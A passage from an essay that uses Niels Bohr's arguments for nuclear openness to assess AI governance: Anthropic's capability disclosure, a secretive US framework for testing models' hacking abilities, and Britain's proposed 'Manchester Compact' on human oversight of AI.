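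In Bohr's terms, Anthropic made a political disclosure and withheld the technology. It told the world what the model could do, which gave other companies and governments a reason to prepare. This is consistent with Bohr's memoranda, since he never proposed giving anyone a weapon to win their trust. He would probably have had more to say about the announcement's limits, because a company can warn foreign governments but cannot offer them inspection or negotiate over what each side will give up.

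Bohr's reasoning is also less useful for deciding whether to use a temporary lead in this way. He told Roosevelt that a lead in bombs would be worth little once others had caught up. A lead in finding software flaws can have lasting value, because rivals who catch up later can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed everywhere. The benefit is smaller for organisations that are slow to install fixes and for those that Anthropic did not select.

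### Secret testing and the Manchester Compact

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models. The Next Web notes that the framework reportedly did not cover open models, even though nobody can recall them after release. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

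Bohr's argument applies here. If a foreign government knows that American officials are examining a powerful hacking model, but not what they are looking for or what they do with the results, it may assume they are preparing to use the model. American companies and voters cannot judge the reviews either. Officials have a fair reason to keep some test questions and newly found flaws secret, but they could still publish who runs the reviews, which models are covered, what counts as a failure and what happens next. Özcan and colleagues make a similar complaint about companies, whose safety policies outsiders often cannot check.

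The British government has proposed an agreement closer to what Bohr wanted. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

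The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact could involve the governments that most distrust one another. Disclosing incidents would be a fairly easy first step, because a government can describe an accident without publishing a model or opening a military laboratory. Bohr wrote in 1950 that even a common declaration in favour of openness would help, but he also thought promises were inadequate without access to check them. The compact's value will depend heavily on who carries out the independent checks and what they may see.

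Bohr wanted the leading country to make the offer, because it had the most to share. Britain does not have the most capable models, so it can host the negotiations but has much less to concede. An American offer to open its largest AI projects to Chinese inspectors, in return for the same access in China, would be much closer to what Bohr asked Marshall to propose in 1948. It would also raise the old problems of who goes first and what inspectors might learn that has nothing to do with the agreement.
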